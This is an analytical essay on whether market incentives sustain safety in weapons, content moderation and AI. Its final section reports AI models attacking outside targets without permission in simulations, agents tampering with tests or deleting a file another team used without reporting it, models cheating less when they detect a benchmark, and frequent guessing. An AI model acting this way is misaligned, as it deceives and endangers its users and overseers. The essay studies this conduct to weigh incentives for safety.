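On the fragility view, armies will use unguided bombs when guidance isn't worth the price. In December 2023 CNN reported a US intelligence assessment that 40 to 45% of the roughly 29,000 air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza since October were unguided.

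Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine in April 2024 that the army preferred unguided bombs for suspected junior militants because guided bombs were expensive, in short supply and better saved for important targets.

The Israeli military replied that unguided bombs are standard weapons in developed armies, that its aircraft calculate the release point to make them highly precise, and that it chooses munitions with the risk to civilians in mind. It also said that a clear majority of the munitions in its strikes were guided, which is roughly consistent with the 55 to 60% implied by the American estimate.

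Watts's figures for the F-16 show that the claim about precision could be true if pilots fly low enough. With a typical aiming error, a bomb released in a steep dive from 3,500 feet misses by about 25 feet, but one released from 18,000 feet misses by about 127 feet. In Iraq in 1991, pilots had to stay high to avoid anti-aircraft fire. Israeli pilots over Gaza faced much less of it and could have flown lower.

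The weak defences may also have made guidance less valuable to Israel. The US Air Force had wanted guided bombs so that it didn't have to send crews back to heavily defended targets. Over Gaza, a second attack put the crew at little risk. If the target was also unimportant to the army, a miss cost little more than another cheap bomb. A miss could also kill the neighbours, but that would affect the choice of bomb only through law, conscience or foreign pressure, all of which belong in *w*.

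If the anonymous sources are right, this was a partial return to the less accurate method to save money, though most of the bombs were still guided. The type of bomb alone doesn't determine how many civilians die, since a guided bomb aimed at an occupied apartment building can kill everyone inside.

Shortages can have the same effect as high prices. Fox points out that campaigns fought with guided munitions against the Islamic State and in Ukraine used them up faster than factories could replace them, which can push armies back to unguided ones. Analysts at RAND have recommended that Western forces find useful ways to add unguided munitions when stocks of guided ones run low. A long war can therefore reduce the safety gain even if every commander would prefer a guided bomb.

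### The programme the Pentagon cut

In August 2021 an American drone hit a car in Kabul that its operators believed was carrying enemy fighters. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. After that strike, and newspaper investigations of many earlier ones, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce harm to civilians.

The Department of Defense (DoD) published the plan in August 2022, with 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. These included hiring specialists at each military command, opening a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and building a database of incidents. The plan also called for "red teams" to question whether planners have misidentified a target, a mistake that better guidance can't correct.

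In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported what had happened to the plan. By February 2025 the department had mostly achieved seven of its 11 objectives and partly achieved the other four. That month the acting policy chief and the secretary of the army each proposed eliminating the centre or cutting it heavily. By April 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had still not announced a decision, but much of the work had stopped anyway:

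- The steering committee had not met since December 2024.
- The army had stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors.
- The department had lost or reassigned many of the specialists.
- The centre had lost large numbers of staff, including leaders.

An official at one command told the Inspector General that it had largely shed its staff and duties in this area by March 2025, within weeks of the proposals. Another official didn't want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. A sign that the leadership no longer cared was enough to make them stop without an order. In the switching rule, *w* fell although no price had changed.

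The law had not changed either. Congress requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run the centre. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the centre. The law kept the centre open but could not make officials put much effort into it.

The programme also had weaknesses before 2025. Commands struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee didn't settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. The programme was also less than three years old, whereas Alcoa's managers had worked under O'Neill's rules for 13 years when he left.

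The military even had a self-interested reason to keep it. Officials told the Inspector General that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions and staff time, and that the cuts put missions and American personnel at greater risk. But the savings from avoiding such mistakes are harder to see in a budget than the specialists' salaries, which are easy to cut.

Elbridge Colby, the department's policy chief, answered that the department was complying with the law because it had appointed the required senior official and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to comply and said policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. A review of that policy is due by the end of 2026. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, disputed several findings and said the department continued to meet its legal duties. The Inspector General replied that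 the law requires the senior official to oversee the policy as well as hold the post, and left both recommendations open.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) puts the number of children killed at 123. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to the American broadcaster KEYT.

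The legal journal Just Security reports that the weapon was a Tomahawk, a guided cruise missile. It also reports that a preliminary American inquiry found US forces likely responsible and blamed outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. So the missile's guidance seems to have worked, and the mistake was in choosing the target.

Why nobody caught the mistake is less clear, and accounts have changed. In March, officials quoted in The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old target data, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By September, according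 to Outlook India, Pentagon investigators were naming reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing factor, along with outdated intelligence and old satellite images.

In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame for the school strike in Iran. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure from Congress later that month. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in September.

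It is therefore uncertain whether the cuts to the civilian-harm programme contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, relays a Bloomberg investigation that lists staffing cuts among the causes. That is plausible, since red teams and specialists in civilian harm existed partly to catch such errors. But an official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years, so some began before the cuts, and a fully staffed programme might have missed the school too. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, whatever the reason.

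The self-interest view correctly predicts that guided weapons would outlast the programme, because any commander wants to hit the target. But hitting the target protects civilians only if someone has checked what is there. An army can stop paying for that check and keep every military advantage of a guided missile, at least until it wastes one on a target with no military value, such as a school.

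Checking targets could become cheaper. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note saying one was a school* describes a proposal from targeting experts for software that would compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Someone would still have to act on the flags, and if CNN's sources are right, officials ignored several warnings before the strike on Minab.

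## What happens when the paying customer changes? Content moderation

A social media company could stop paying for moderation, the work of finding and removing hate speech, threats and graphic violence, and still have a site to sell advertising on. Most such companies moderate anyway, partly to keep their advertisers. Users of an ad-funded site pay nothing, so the advertisers are the customers, and few brands want their names next to a racist post.

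Users therefore see fewer harmful posts partly because the company is protecting brands. But advertisers also pay for attention, and harmful posts attract it.

### Advertising and subscriptions

Companies might also moderate simply to please their users. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, model this motive alone. They spread users evenly along a scale, *x*, from 0 to 1 according to how extreme their posts are. A user gains *αx* from posting, so extreme users enjoy it most. Reading is worth *v*, minus the extremeness of every post that is more extreme than the user's own. If the company removes everything above a cut-off *y*, a user below the cut-off gets

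*αx* + *v* − (*y*² − *x*²)/2

People join if this is at least zero or, when there is a fee, at least as large as the fee. People whose posts the company would remove don't join.

A company that lives on advertising wants as many users as possible. It lowers *y* as long as the moderate users it attracts outnumber the extreme ones it drives out. The best cut-off is √(2*v*), and moderating is worthwhile only if *α* is below that same number. A subscription company also cares how much each user will pay. Its best cut-off is stricter, √(2*v*/3), but it gives up on moderation at a lower *α*. If *v* is 0.18, the results are:

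| Value of posting, *α* | Advertising | Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Removes the most extreme 40% | Removes the most extreme 65% |
| 0.4 | Removes the most extreme 40% | Removes nothing |
| 0.7 | Removes nothing | Removes nothing |

In the middle row, the subscription fee keeps moderate users away, and those who still join are extreme enough not to mind each other much. Liu and colleagues therefore expect subscription sites to have either the most extreme content or the least. They compared the written rules of 103 platforms. The only two that did not moderate relied on subscriptions, while ad-funded platforms tended to have looser rules than subscription ones. This fits the model, although written rules are weak evidence of how platforms enforce them.

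They also find that an ad-funded company may not benefit from more accurate filters, because better filters can shrink its audience. So we can't assume that moderation will improve just because the technology does.

### Brand safety against audience size

*Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2024) adds advertisers' preferences. Each advertiser earns *r* for every user it reaches, pays a price, and loses *λ*(1 − *m*) in reputation, where *m* is the share of unsafe posts that the company removes. Each user gets *u* from ordinary posts and *φ*(1 − *m*) from unsafe ones, and loses *γ* for every advertisement. *φ* is positive if users enjoy unsafe posts and negative if they dislike them.

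Removing unsafe posts spares each advertiser a loss of *λ*. But if users enjoy those posts, some will leave, which costs the advertiser *rφ*. When *λ* is no bigger than *rφ*, the company removes nothing. Otherwise it removes at least some, and how much depends on *c*, which measures how expensive moderation is. The figures below use values from one of Madio and Quinn's examples, in which users mildly enjoy unsafe posts (*r* = *u* = 0.9, *γ* = 0.5, *φ* = 0.05).

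| Advertisers' loss, *λ* | Removed if moderation is cheap (*c* = 0.2) | Removed if it is expensive (*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 5% |

When moderation is cheap, the company removes more content as advertisers become more sensitive. When moderation is expensive, removals rise and then fall, because very sensitive advertisers will pay so little that winning them back is no longer worth the cost. The company cuts its ad prices instead, so an advertiser revolt can leave users with less moderation.

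Competition can have the same effect. If users enjoy unsafe posts, or dislike them only slightly, companies relax their rules as they compete harder for users. Madio and Quinn mention the blogging site Tumblr, which banned pornography in 2018 to reassure advertisers and lost nearly 30% of its traffic.

They do not model subscriptions, but without advertisers *λ* drops out, and a company would remove only what its subscribers dislike. The same should apply to AI companion services funded by monthly fees.

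### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

Both models depend on whether harmful posts attract or repel users. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 test of this, run without the platforms' help. The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

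For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded data. Then, for six weeks, it hid toxic text from about half of the users, chosen at random. Software scored every post and comment by predicting what share of people would call it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, which removed about 7% of posts and comments and cut the average toxicity of what these users saw by 73%. The posts below moved up to fill the gap, so a casual user would not easily notice.

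| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Down 9% | No clear change | Down 7% |
| Advertisements seen | Down 27% | Down 6% | Not measured |

Toxic posts therefore kept people on the sites and looking at advertisements. To earn as much as before from these users, Facebook would have to charge about 37% more per advertisement, and Twitter about 6% more. It is uncertain whether advertisers would pay that much for a cleaner site.

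Users who saw less toxicity also spent 22% more time on other sites, such as Reddit. If only one company removes toxic posts, it can lose users to its rivals, a risk that would be smaller if they all did it. The users' own posts also became 25 to 30% less toxic, so removing toxic posts may discourage new ones.

The participants were heavy desktop users, and the extension did not work on phones. A company that cleaned up its whole site would also change what everyone else posted, which an experiment on a few hundred people cannot reproduce.

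### YouTube in 2017

In March 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that YouTube was running advertisements on racist and hateful videos. Large advertisers withdrew, and some video makers lost up to 80% of their daily income, according to The Daily Dot's *YouTubers warn*. In January 2018 YouTube tightened its review of videos and stopped paying advertising money to channels with fewer than 1,000 subscribers or fewer than 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. Kumar (2019), in *The algorithmic dance*, argues that the advertisers' revolt gradually changed what kind of content dominated the site.

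This is the clearest case of advertisers forcing a company to act. But YouTube often removed the advertisements from videos and left the videos up. That protects the brand completely and the viewer only indirectly, because people have less reason to make videos that earn nothing.

Some YouTube video makers found another source of income. *YouTube "Adpocalypse"* (Andres, Rossi and Tremblay, 2023) studied video makers on Patreon, a site where supporters pay creators a monthly fee, and compared those who also used YouTube with those who never had. After YouTube changed its rules, the YouTube users published more material for paying subscribers, and the titles of that material became more toxic. Patreon has no advertisers, so its rules were much looser. Some of the harm removed from YouTube had therefore moved to Patreon, although a video behind a paywall usually reaches fewer people.

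### X after the sale

Elon Musk, who thought Twitter had been removing too much content, bought the company in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Within days it dropped its policy on COVID-19 misinformation, and it then reinstated most suspended accounts. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) explains that X's definitions of hateful content changed little but its penalties became much softer. X now generally shows hateful posts to fewer people instead of deleting them. It suspended 104,565 accounts for hate speech in the first half of 2022 and 2,326 in the second half of 2024, a fall of 98%.

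Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, sampled English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023. They searched for slurs and used software to discard posts that were probably not hateful. After the sale, hateful posts were about 50% more common, while posts in general rose by 8%. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, far more than likes on ordinary posts did.

The sale may not have caused all of this. Hateful posts began increasing shortly before it, perhaps because users expected looser rules. The highest peak came in April 2023, during a boycott of Bud Light beer over an advertisement with a transgender influencer. But even without the worst week, the increase is 44%.

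X says that what matters is how many people see such posts. In July 2023 it reported that posts it had labelled as hateful reached 81% fewer people than ordinary ones. We can't tell from that comparison whether users saw more or less hate than before the sale. Musk posted graphs of falling views but didn't explain how X had counted them. Stray thinks both sides could be right, because the number of hateful posts could have risen while views of them fell.

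Outsiders can no longer easily check content moderation on X, because the company ended academic researchers' access to its data in 2023. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says a study like Hickey's is now basically impossible. Companies can buy samples of the data, but Stray puts the price at $42,000 a month or more.

Many advertisers left after the sale. GroupM, the world's largest buyer of advertising, called Twitter a high-risk platform, and in July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. According to figures cited by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the average price of a thousand advertisements fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024.

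Neither the self-interest view nor the fragility view predicted this. X still had a financial reason to moderate when it relaxed its rules, and it lost a lot of money by ignoring that reason. Musk had taken X private and could accept losses that ordinary shareholders might not have. Another possible explanation comes from Madio and Quinn's model, in which a company may cut its prices if moderation costs more than the advertisers are worth. But X relaxed its rules before most of the advertisers had left, so Musk's beliefs probably mattered more.

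### The end of the advertisers' alliance

An advertiser that leaves a platform on its own loses an audience and barely affects the platform's income. Even many advertisers leaving together may not reduce it enough to matter. In July 2020 more than a thousand companies stopped advertising on Facebook over hate speech, but its revenue that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier, because most of its income came from millions of smaller businesses.

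Advertisers had tried to coordinate through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers set up in 2019. GARM wrote common definitions of content that should not carry advertising. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several of its members, alleging an illegal boycott. Two days later the federation closed GARM. The federation denied breaking competition law but said the allegations had drained its resources.

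In June 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic, on the condition that Omnicom not join others in steering advertising away from publishers because of their political views. A client can still tell Omnicom where not to advertise. Because a few agencies place a large share of all advertising, the FTC is concerned that an agreement among them could deprive a lawful publisher of income. Agreements between rivals not to buy from someone have long been suspect under competition law.

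Here the government weakened an incentive for safety without changing any rule about harmful posts. In the switching rule, *w* fell for every platform, because each had less reason to fear that its advertisers would leave together. Nobody has measured how much this reduced moderation.

### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. It also lifted some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. Meta would focus its automated filters on serious harms such as terrorism, child abuse and fraud, and would mostly act on other violations only after a user complained.

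Advertisers had not asked for this, and Meta had no new owner. Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called the recent presidential election a cultural tipping point in favour of free speech. He admitted that Meta would catch less of the harmful material. Advertisers hardly reacted, and Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was 16% higher than a year earlier.

In its report for that quarter, Meta said that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These are small shares of a very large number of views. Meta reported little change in most other categories.

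But Meta counts only posts that break its current rules. If it permits an insult that it used to forbid, the insult is no longer counted, even if more people see it. The violence figures are more informative than the hate speech figures because the rules on hate speech changed most.

### Scam advertisements

Sometimes the paying customer does the harm. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. It banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that threshold, Meta charged suspected scammers more.

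According to Reuters, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried higher legal risk. Even if it had paid the maximum fine every year, it would have kept about $6 billion a year of that income. According to a document from early 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue.

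Meta replied that the documents gave a selective picture. It called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements, but gave no corrected figure. It said that 0.15% was not a hard limit, that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that it had removed more than 134 million such advertisements in 2025.

Reuters also reported that Meta planned to reduce the share of revenue from these sources each year, so the company was not indifferent. But the people who lose money to scams are not Meta's paying customers, and other advertisers have little reason to complain unless their own brands suffer. If Vogel is right that few companies lose sales over their conduct, concern for its reputation won't deter Meta when fines are too small to do so.

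### The case for removing less

Supporters of the changes at X and Meta say the earlier moderation was not purely a safety measure. Much of what companies removed was lawful, and some of it was true or open to debate. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a newspaper's story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. For several months in 2021 Facebook removed claims that COVID-19 was man-made, then reversed the policy when the virus's origin became seriously disputed. Supporters argue that when a company silences people by mistake, it also harms them and those who wanted to hear them.

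Moderation mistakes are common. Meta said in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals may have been wrong. Hickey and colleagues found that only 44 of 100 posts containing slurs were clearly harmful. Even after software filtered the posts, nine in 100 were still not clearly harmful, including some that condemned the slur and some in which members of a targeted group used it about themselves.

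Suppose a filter removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and a more cautious setting removes 500, 25 of them wrongly. Switching to the cautious setting prevents 125 wrongful removals but leaves up 375 more harmful posts, so it is an improvement only if a wrongful removal does more than three times as much damage as a harmful post. People who disagree about that ratio can disagree about whether safety has fallen, even if they accept the same figures.

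Advertisers' interests are also a poor guide to how much content a company should remove. Madio and Quinn find that a company removes too much when users barely mind unsafe posts but advertisers could lose a lot from them, because its decisions then mostly reflect the advertisers' interests.

Even the benefit to readers is less certain than it seems. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from some of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect. The users who had toxic posts hidden also felt lonelier, possibly because many of those posts came from people they knew or from their own political side.

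The study is evidence against treating every removed post as a gain, but most of the case for moderation concerns people other than the reader. The same researchers stress that studies have linked online hate to violence against minorities. Someone whom a mob threatens online is also worse off, whether or not the onlookers' mood changes.

### What European law kept in place

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. It requires them to act on reports of illegal content, give users reasons for removing their posts, and hear appeals. They must also assess the risks their services create, publish a searchable archive of advertisements, and give researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue. The Act does not require platforms to remove lawful posts, even offensive ones.

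European law therefore protected procedures more than any particular level of moderation. X's softer penalties and Meta's looser rules on hateful speech applied in Europe too. But Meta ended fact-checking only in the United States, and European law is one plausible reason. European users can still appeal a removal, which addresses part of the free-speech complaint.

Laws can change what people post. In 2017, Germany passed a law requiring platforms to delete illegal posts quickly. Studies reviewed by Madio and Quinn found that the law made tweets on sensitive subjects less hateful, and that attacks on refugees fell in the places where it had the most effect.

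The European Commission has been slow to punish breaches. It told X in July 2024 that the platform appeared to be breaking the Act, but didn't fine X until December 2025. The €120 million fine was for three breaches, including X's refusal to give researchers data. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into sexualised images that people were making with Grok, X's chatbot. The following month it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act.

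X was fined over its transparency and design, not over how much hate speech it carried. Enforcement also carries political risks. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the Act, from entering the country. But neither X's owner nor the US government can repeal the Act, and it has survived a change in both.

### Separating advertisers, owners and politics

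X's new owner, the advertisers' withdrawal and the shift in American politics came within a few years of each other, so a rise in hateful posts on one site can't tell us which mattered most. Better comparisons would help:

- **Advertisers.** Companies sell far more advertising in some languages and on some subjects than others. If advertisers drive moderation, it should be strictest where the most advertising is at stake and loosen when they leave.
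- **Owners.** Other platforms went through the same elections without being sold. If the owner made the difference, X should have diverged from them after October 2022 and not in the weeks before.
- **Politics.** A platform often has the same owner and many of the same advertisers in Europe and the United States. If moderation loosened only for American users after the 2024 election, American politics would be the likeliest cause.

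All three comparisons need a count of views rather than posts, and a definition of harm that stays the same when a company rewrites its rules. The best source would be a random sample of everything users saw each month since 2021, including posts the company later deleted. Independent raters could judge the sample by a single standard, and they would also need to check a sample of removals for mistakes.

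Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from large platforms under the Digital Services Act, but only to study risks within the European Union. They may therefore still lack the American data needed for the comparison.

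## Which AI safety features earn their cost

Unlike social media companies, AI companies mostly sell to the people who use their models, or to businesses that build products on them. Customers who get a bad answer can complain or switch to a rival, which gives companies a reason to fix failures that customers notice. But AI can also harm customers without their noticing, as well as people who aren't customers.

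### How alignment training spread

A language model first learns to predict the next words in a huge amount of text. A model trained only this way may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI corrected this. Contractors wrote sample answers and ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI then trained the language model to give answers that the second model predicted would rank highly.

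OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Alignment training had made the smaller model more useful than one over 100 times its size, and the smaller model also invented facts less often. Other companies soon adopted similar methods.

Paul Christiano and other researchers had developed the basic technique by 2017, partly because they hoped it would help control more powerful systems. Its use then spread because it was profitable. Similarly, governments paid for solar panels when the technology was new, and people later bought them because of their low price.

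InstructGPT became better at doing what the customer wanted, even when that was harmful. When explicitly asked for abusive text, it wrote more abusive text than GPT-3 did. Training on ratings also rewards answers that look right to the rater, even when they are wrong.

### Does a model have to be safe to sell?

Some people in AI argue that companies will have to solve alignment to make money. *Want to win the AGI race?* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) suggests that alignment could become the main obstacle to releasing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He argues that a company's board, employees and government would not let it release a system that many experts thought might destroy humanity. Even if experts had no such fears, he doubts that businesses across the economy could use a model that might break the law. He expects society to react clumsily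 but intensely, as it did to COVID-19.

Aschenbrenner's argument relies less on customers than on officials, journalists and staff, so it depends on those three groups recognising a dangerous model before its release. Their pressure belongs in *w*, the part of the switching rule that covers law, norms and reputation.

Alignment has become a selling point. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls the model the most intelligent and best-aligned in the world. Before the release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outside targets without permission more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so customers did not get the version it tested.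 Still, the finding did not prevent the release.

Sceptics reply that customers pay for safety they can see. A company will spend heavily to stop its chatbot insulting people, because insults make the news. But customers can't easily check whether a model would behave as well if it were more powerful or thought nobody was watching. If a company mainly trains away visible failures, its model may appear safe while less visible problems remain.

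*The case for AGI safety products*, by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, takes a position between these two. It argues that selling safety products makes sense only if market incentives are close enough to the incentives for preventing extreme harm. Software that monitors AI agents might meet this condition. Businesses want to stop agents leaking private data, and a monitor that catches leaks might also help catch an agent working against its developer. The post assumes that future systems will resemble current ones closely enough for lessons from today's products to apply.

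The post's author had a stake in the answer because Apollo was becoming a company at the time, but acknowledged that the idea was unproven. One reader raised the offset view, asking whether businesses would simply deploy more AI once monitors made it reliable. The author thought this plausible for commercial uses but expected the safety benefits to outweigh the risk.

### Who is harmed, and who notices

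The two sides often discuss different safety features. An AI company has the strongest commercial reason to provide a safety feature when it prevents harm that customers would suffer and notice.

| Feature | Who bears the harm when it fails | What the buyer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | The customer | Most failures |
| Not inventing facts | The customer and anyone who relies on the answer | Errors that someone checks |
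| Not cheating on tasks | The customer, sometimes colleagues or outsiders | Little, unless someone inspects the work |
| Resisting hostile text | The customer and people whose data the customer holds | Often nothing until an attack succeeds |
| Refusing to help attack third parties | Outsiders | The refusals, which can be a nuisance |
| Not pursuing hidden aims | Possibly everyone | Nothing, while the aims stay hidden |

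Hostile text is text that an attacker plants in a web page or an email, hoping that an AI agent will read it and obey. A business that has lost data this way will pay for protection, but one that hasn't may find it hard to tell whether a model resists hostile text or has avoided harm only by chance.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes a similar distinction between accidents that harm customers and accidents that harm third parties. Bad advice from a chatbot harms a customer, while a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes harms third parties, possibly before any customer has used it. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, reviews economic theory and concludes that markets do more to discourage accidents that harm customers. Third parties have to rely mainly on the law.

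Markets can also fail to protect customers. In the models Trout reviews, companies generally take less care when buyers know less about a product's safety. Independent ratings can help buyers compare products. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that publishes crash ratings, and several organisations now publish something similar for AI.

### Guessing

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests whether they admit when they don't know a fact. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one and a refusal counts as zero, on a scale from −100 to 100. A guess therefore improves the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

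When the reliability benchmark began in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score later reached 44. Customers were getting more reliable answers, partly because the models knew more.

The firm also reports how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) give these rates:

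| Model | Company | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the remaining questions and the second on 11%, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second about 4. A lawyer or an engineer would presumably pay to avoid the 20 extra wrong answers.

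Yet companies with similar customers have made very different choices. One possible reason is that many tests count only right answers, so a guess with even a 10% chance of success raises the expected score. Some customers may also prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, especially if they never check whether the answer is right. And a low guessing rate is of little use on its own. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, while the most accurate models were large ones from leading companies.

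### Cheating

Cheating by an AI agent is harder for a customer to detect than a wrong fact. For example, the agent might tamper with the test meant to check its work and then report success. Researchers call this reward hacking because the agent earns a good score without doing the job properly.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Each model faces 25 scenarios, with repeated runs, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated:

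| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. So at least two companies have found it worthwhile to reduce cheating, and their rivals could presumably do the same at some cost. But the model that cheated least, GPT-6.2 Astra, also had the highest guessing rate in the earlier table, so a buyer can't infer from one good result that a company has addressed everything else customers care about.

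Asking the model about its behaviour doesn't help much either. AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026 and found that all of them took forbidden shortcuts without being prompted to cheat. When asked afterwards, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Published rankings give companies a reason to improve, but they can mislead if models behave better during tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covers one situation, and peralice calls it very tentative.

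Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that companies can't train on them, but a model may still detect that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If they can, a model could behave well in tests and worse in real use. A company could then gain sales from a high ranking while its customers got a less safe model than the ranking suggested, perhaps without anyone at the company intending it.

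### Protecting people who are not customers

A customer who wants help attacking someone will not pay for a model that refuses to give it. Honest customers gain little from such refusals and are sometimes refused by mistake, for example when a model takes a chemistry student for a poisoner. So if companies responded only to customer demand, they would spend very little on making models refuse these requests.

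But companies do spend money on these refusals. Gray Swan tests how easily people can talk models into helping with chemical weapons. A single attempt got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7%. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

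These gains are mostly intended. The companies may have acted out of conviction or fear of lawsuits, regulation and disgrace. In either case, the safeguards depend on *w* and are likely to weaken if it falls, even if the market for AI doesn't change.

Hidden aims are a harder problem, because a model that concealed its aims well would satisfy customers and might also pass the company's own tests. The company has a strong interest in not being harmed by its own model, but it may underestimate the risk, and it wouldn't learn of the mistake from sales figures or customer complaints.

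### Safety scores that rise with ability

Safety test scores can also improve without any extra work on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined standard ability tests into one score for each of dozens of models, then checked how closely various safety tests tracked that score. Several tracked it very closely, including tests of ethical knowledge and of common misconceptions. A company could raise its results on those tests just by building a more capable model and then describe this as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

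On other safety tests, resistance to users who try to trick a model into misbehaving was much less closely related to ability. Models' knowledge of dangerous subjects grew with ability, so the more capable models were less safe on that measure.

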